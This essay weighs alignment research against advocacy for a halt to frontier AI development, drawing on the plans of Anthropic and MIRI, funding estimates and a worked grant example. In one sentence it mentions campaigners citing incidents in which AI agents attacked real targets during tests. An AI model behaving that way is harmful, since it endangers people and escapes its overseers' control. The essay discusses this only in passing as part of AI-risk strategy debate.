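Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out plans for several scenarios, from one where alignment is fairly easy to one where it is essentially unsolvable. In the unsolvable case, the company would gather as much evidence as it could that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe, and would "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from building dangerous AI. In a slightly better case, the world might put its effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

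Some of what Anthropic did in 2026 resembles this. In a June post that MIRI quotes, it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Hubinger publicly acknowledged that there was no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But the company kept training stronger models, and Amodei still opposes a general pause.

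Anthropic can fairly reply that its condition for sounding the full alarm has not been met, since nobody has shown that alignment is unsolvable. But this condition is a weakness of the plan. Failing to find a solution is at best weak evidence that none exists, so researchers could fail for decades without meeting it. MIRI changed course because it thought research was too slow, a condition that is much easier to meet. If superintelligence arrives in a few years, a solution that takes thirty years to find will come too late.

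The plan also leaves Anthropic to judge when the evidence is bad enough to ask governments to stop the models, and the company makes its money from those models. The June statement helps a little, because governments could use an option to pause without waiting for Anthropic to decide. Anyone deciding whether to work there or rely on its plan should ask what result would make the company stop, and who outside the company would see it.

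### Where the money and people are

One argument for moving effort towards a halt is that few people work on it. Dickens makes this argument in a review of 77 organisations working on AI policy or on AI's effects on animals, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He ranks advocacy, such as talking to lawmakers and drafting bills, above both technical and policy research. AI companies already fund technical safety research, and several funders are looking for neglected ideas in it, but the companies spend most of their policy money opposing safety rules. Research also takes years to produce results, and he doubts that many years are left.

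He thinks neither strategy is likely to prevent extinction, but is more hopeful about policy. He argues that researchers know enough about alignment to say they are nowhere near solving it, whereas it is less clear how hard it would be to pass good laws. In 2024, California's legislature passed a significant AI safety bill, SB 1047, which failed only because the governor vetoed it. But a state law about safety precautions is much easier to pass than an international halt, so this near miss is better evidence about the prospects for regulation than for a ban.

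According to the review's summary, funding for implementation (advocacy and turning ideas into enforceable rules) is less than 10% of funding for research. This figure comes from "quick estimates", and Dickens's evidence for his comparison is thin. He asked ChatGPT to count, and it found about twice as many people and twice as much money in research as in policy. He reports that it made mistakes, left out small organisations and independent researchers, and counted as policy a lot of work that was really policy research or unrelated to extinction. He therefore believes the true imbalance is larger. He also cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn data, of three governance researchers for every governance advocate.

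Combining these two ratios gives a similar answer. Out of every twelve people, eight would do technical research, three policy research and one advocacy, which is about 9% as many advocates as researchers. But the two counts probably cover different groups of people, and staff numbers are only a rough guide to money. The figure would be 14% if technical research and policy had equal numbers, and 4% if technical research were five times as large. Advocacy looks like the smaller field in all three cases, but the exact figure is unreliable.

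MIRI's accounts give firmer and more recent figures, but only for one organisation. MIRI had about seven communications staff in late 2025 and expected to spend $7.1 million that year. For 2026, it projected spending of about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance. It spent up to $7.7 million a year when it mainly did alignment research, so the new strategy costs about as much as the old one.

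In 2024 MIRI did not know whether the people who had funded its alignment research would also pay for advocacy. Its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million of a $6 million goal, including matching funds. Many past donors had accepted the change, since returning donors gave 62% of the individual donations. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and that MIRI's reserves roughly tripled.

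Moskovitz gave about three times as much as the fundraiser's roughly 350 supporters and their matching grant combined. In a field this small, one large gift can make last year's funding estimate out of date. Because of this gift, a funder who agrees with everything MIRI says might now do more good by supporting a smaller group that drafts legislation and has no such reserves.

### A research grant or an advocacy grant?

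Suppose a funder has $1 million to give either to alignment researchers or to a group that lobbies for a halt. The chance of a good outcome is 5% without a halt and 50% with one, as in the original three-number example. The funder also makes these assumptions:

1. The research grant adds 20 in a million to the chance of a good outcome, whether or not a halt happens.
2. Advocacy has a tenth of the money that research has. Doubling either field's budget would move its own target by the same amount, so a dollar goes ten times as far in advocacy. The advocacy grant can therefore move the chance of a halt by 200 in a million.
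3. There is an 80% chance that the advocacy moves it up and a 20% chance that it backfires and moves it down by the same amount.

On average, the advocacy grant raises the chance of a halt by 0.6 × 200, or 120 in a million. A halt adds 45 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, so the grant is worth 0.45 × 120, or 54 in a million, compared with 20 for research. The funder should choose advocacy. The table shows what happens when one assumption at a time is wrong by a factor of two:

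| Change | Research grant (in a million) | Advocacy grant (in a million) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 54 | Advocacy |
| Research achieves twice as much | 40 | 54 | Advocacy |
| Advocacy has a fifth of research's money, not a tenth | 20 | 27 | Advocacy |
| A halt helps half as much | 20 | 27 | Advocacy |
| Advocacy backfires 40% of the time, not 20% | 20 | 18 | Research |

Only the chance of backfiring reverses the choice on its own, and it does so at about 39%. It has such a large effect because each backfire cancels a success. Two of the milder changes together would also reverse the choice. The chance of a halt makes no difference here, because the research is equally useful either way.

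The chance of backfiring is also the estimate with the least evidence behind it. Dickens studied protests and found that peaceful ones raised public support. He infers that milder advocacy is unlikely to do harm, but he has no direct evidence for this. Some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default, though he does not understand why they think so. He also thinks much past advocacy did backfire, because it convinced people that AI was important and they then set out to build it. A funder can reduce this risk by supporting groups that talk more about AI's dangers than its power, and by asking people who have worked in a legislature what they think of those groups.

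Funders will also find a campaign's results harder to check. An alignment team can publish experiments that other researchers can repeat. When a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser turned to why anyone should choose it over other groups, MIRI staff defended trying many unusual things that each have a small chance of working, without exhaustively justifying each one. That may be the right way to run a campaign, but donors must then rely mostly on trust in the people involved.

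### Should everyone work on a halt?

Some supporters of a halt would shift more than the next grant away from alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence, and MIRI expects a catastrophe unless governments suspend frontier AI research. If they are right, a year of alignment research adds almost nothing and may do harm by reassuring people or speeding up AI. It also uses time the researcher could have spent working towards a halt, the only approach that might work.

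Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint, but thinks it would be a mistake for people in AI safety to abandon technical work for it. He sees many realistic futures, with and without a substantial halt, in which technical research affects whether humanity survives. He adds that technical work can help make the case for restraint. For example, campaigners now cite incidents in which AI agents attacked real targets during tests. Carlsmith works for an AI company, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but he also says what would change his mind. If he were highly confident that humanity survives only in futures with an international ban lasting several decades, focusing on a ban would make more sense.

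The disagreement is mostly about that belief. Neither pessimism about alignment nor the view that the next dollar would do more good in advocacy is enough to justify focusing only on advocacy. Suppose one person controlled all the money in both fields in the funder's example. On the same assumptions, the best division is in proportion to what doubling each budget would add, which gives advocacy 21% and research 79%. Advocacy now has about 9%, so each new donor should choose advocacy until its share reaches 21%, but most of the money should stay in research.

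Now suppose this person is 90% sure that alignment research achieves nothing. The same calculation gives advocacy 73% and research 27%. At 99% confidence, research still gets about 4%. The formula is unreliable at that extreme because it assigns enormous value to the first dollar in an empty field, so it never gives a strategy zero. But it suggests that people need to be very confident before they drop one strategy completely. Those who expect research to do more harm than good, however, should give it nothing, even if they are much less sure.

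The field can pursue both technical research and a halt without every organisation doing both. MIRI can spend nearly all its money on pursuing a halt while other groups do research, and one demand may be easier to explain in a campaign than two. The danger is that MIRI persuades too many people to turn away from research. One reader of its 2024 announcement predicted that MIRI would fail to gain much political influence but would succeed in putting people off technical research. Recruiting new people into advocacy avoids most of this problem, and so does hiring people with policy experience, which MIRI says it wants to do.

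### Personal fit

A field's averages are a poor guide for one person. In the funder's example, an average advocacy grant does 2.7 times as much good as an average research grant. Someone who would be an average advocate but is four times as productive as the average researcher would therefore do more good by staying in research. Differences of that size are common if the best researchers are each worth dozens of ordinary ones, as Larsen and colleagues believed. For people who would be about average at both, the field's needs matter more than their own talents.

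Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote the essay about playing to your outs, moved in the other direction. He founded Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he decided a couple of years later that such research was plentiful and that the field needed people to explain the findings to the public. He has since appeared in a viral video with Sanders and in the trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc*, which had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April. His decision reflects diminishing returns in one speciality. It doesn't show that research on how to align AI is plentiful, since demonstrating that a model misbehaves is much easier than fixing it.

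Good advocates can be as scarce as good researchers. A commenter on Dickens's review, who advises several governments and international bodies, wrote that the same few people from universities and civil society turn up at every meeting, all of them exhausted. Large companies employ people full-time to sit on the committees that write technical standards. Independent experts need years to become senior enough to be invited, and then struggle to find funding for work that is slow and mostly invisible. A researcher who switches to advocacy today may not have much influence until after the important decisions have been made, so people with existing political experience or contacts have a large advantage when time is short.

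Dickens chose advocacy before he compared particular projects, partly because other people knew more than he did about finding neglected research. He also has no background in policy, and says he probably missed important work there. His review is therefore stronger evidence that advocacy needs more people than that any particular reader should do it.

### Working at an AI company

People who want a halt may still have reason to work for a company that it would restrain, because insiders have had a great deal of influence on the public debate. Coxon's post about his resignation from Anthropic received over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) judged that the warning became far more explosive when Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly backed it. A resignation alone is easy to dismiss as the view of one unhappy employee, so Coxon's warning also needed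 support from someone senior who had stayed.

The employees' letter about pacing AI research is another example. Mowshowitz wrote that it made him noticeably more hopeful that humanity would survive, partly because so many people at the companies were willing to sign. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later counted about 1,337 signatories, including chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A letter from the same number of outsiders would have received far less attention. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano, after warning of a possible loss of control "in the very near term", also joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risk.

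The case against working at an AI company is that employees help it compete, whatever they think of the race. Critics of Anthropic argue that its founders helped to scale up AI at OpenAI while advocating safety, and that the rivalry between the two companies then sped up progress and hype. A respected safety team may also make a company look more trustworthy than it is. Insiders can warn the public about the risks, but salaries, company shares and loyalty to colleagues make it easier to stay quiet. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose sensible-sounding words for the press.

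People who favour a halt have much better reasons to take a job securing model weights or testing models for hidden faults than one improving training methods. Better training methods make the company's models stronger and a halt more urgent. The company would probably replace a researcher who resigned from that work, but good researchers are hard to replace quickly, so the resignation might still slow it down slightly. A halt would need the security and testing work anyway, and a replacement in those jobs might be less willing to report bad results. People who favour a halt should also decide beforehand what would make them speak out or leave, because each further resignation will probably attract less attention than Coxon's did.
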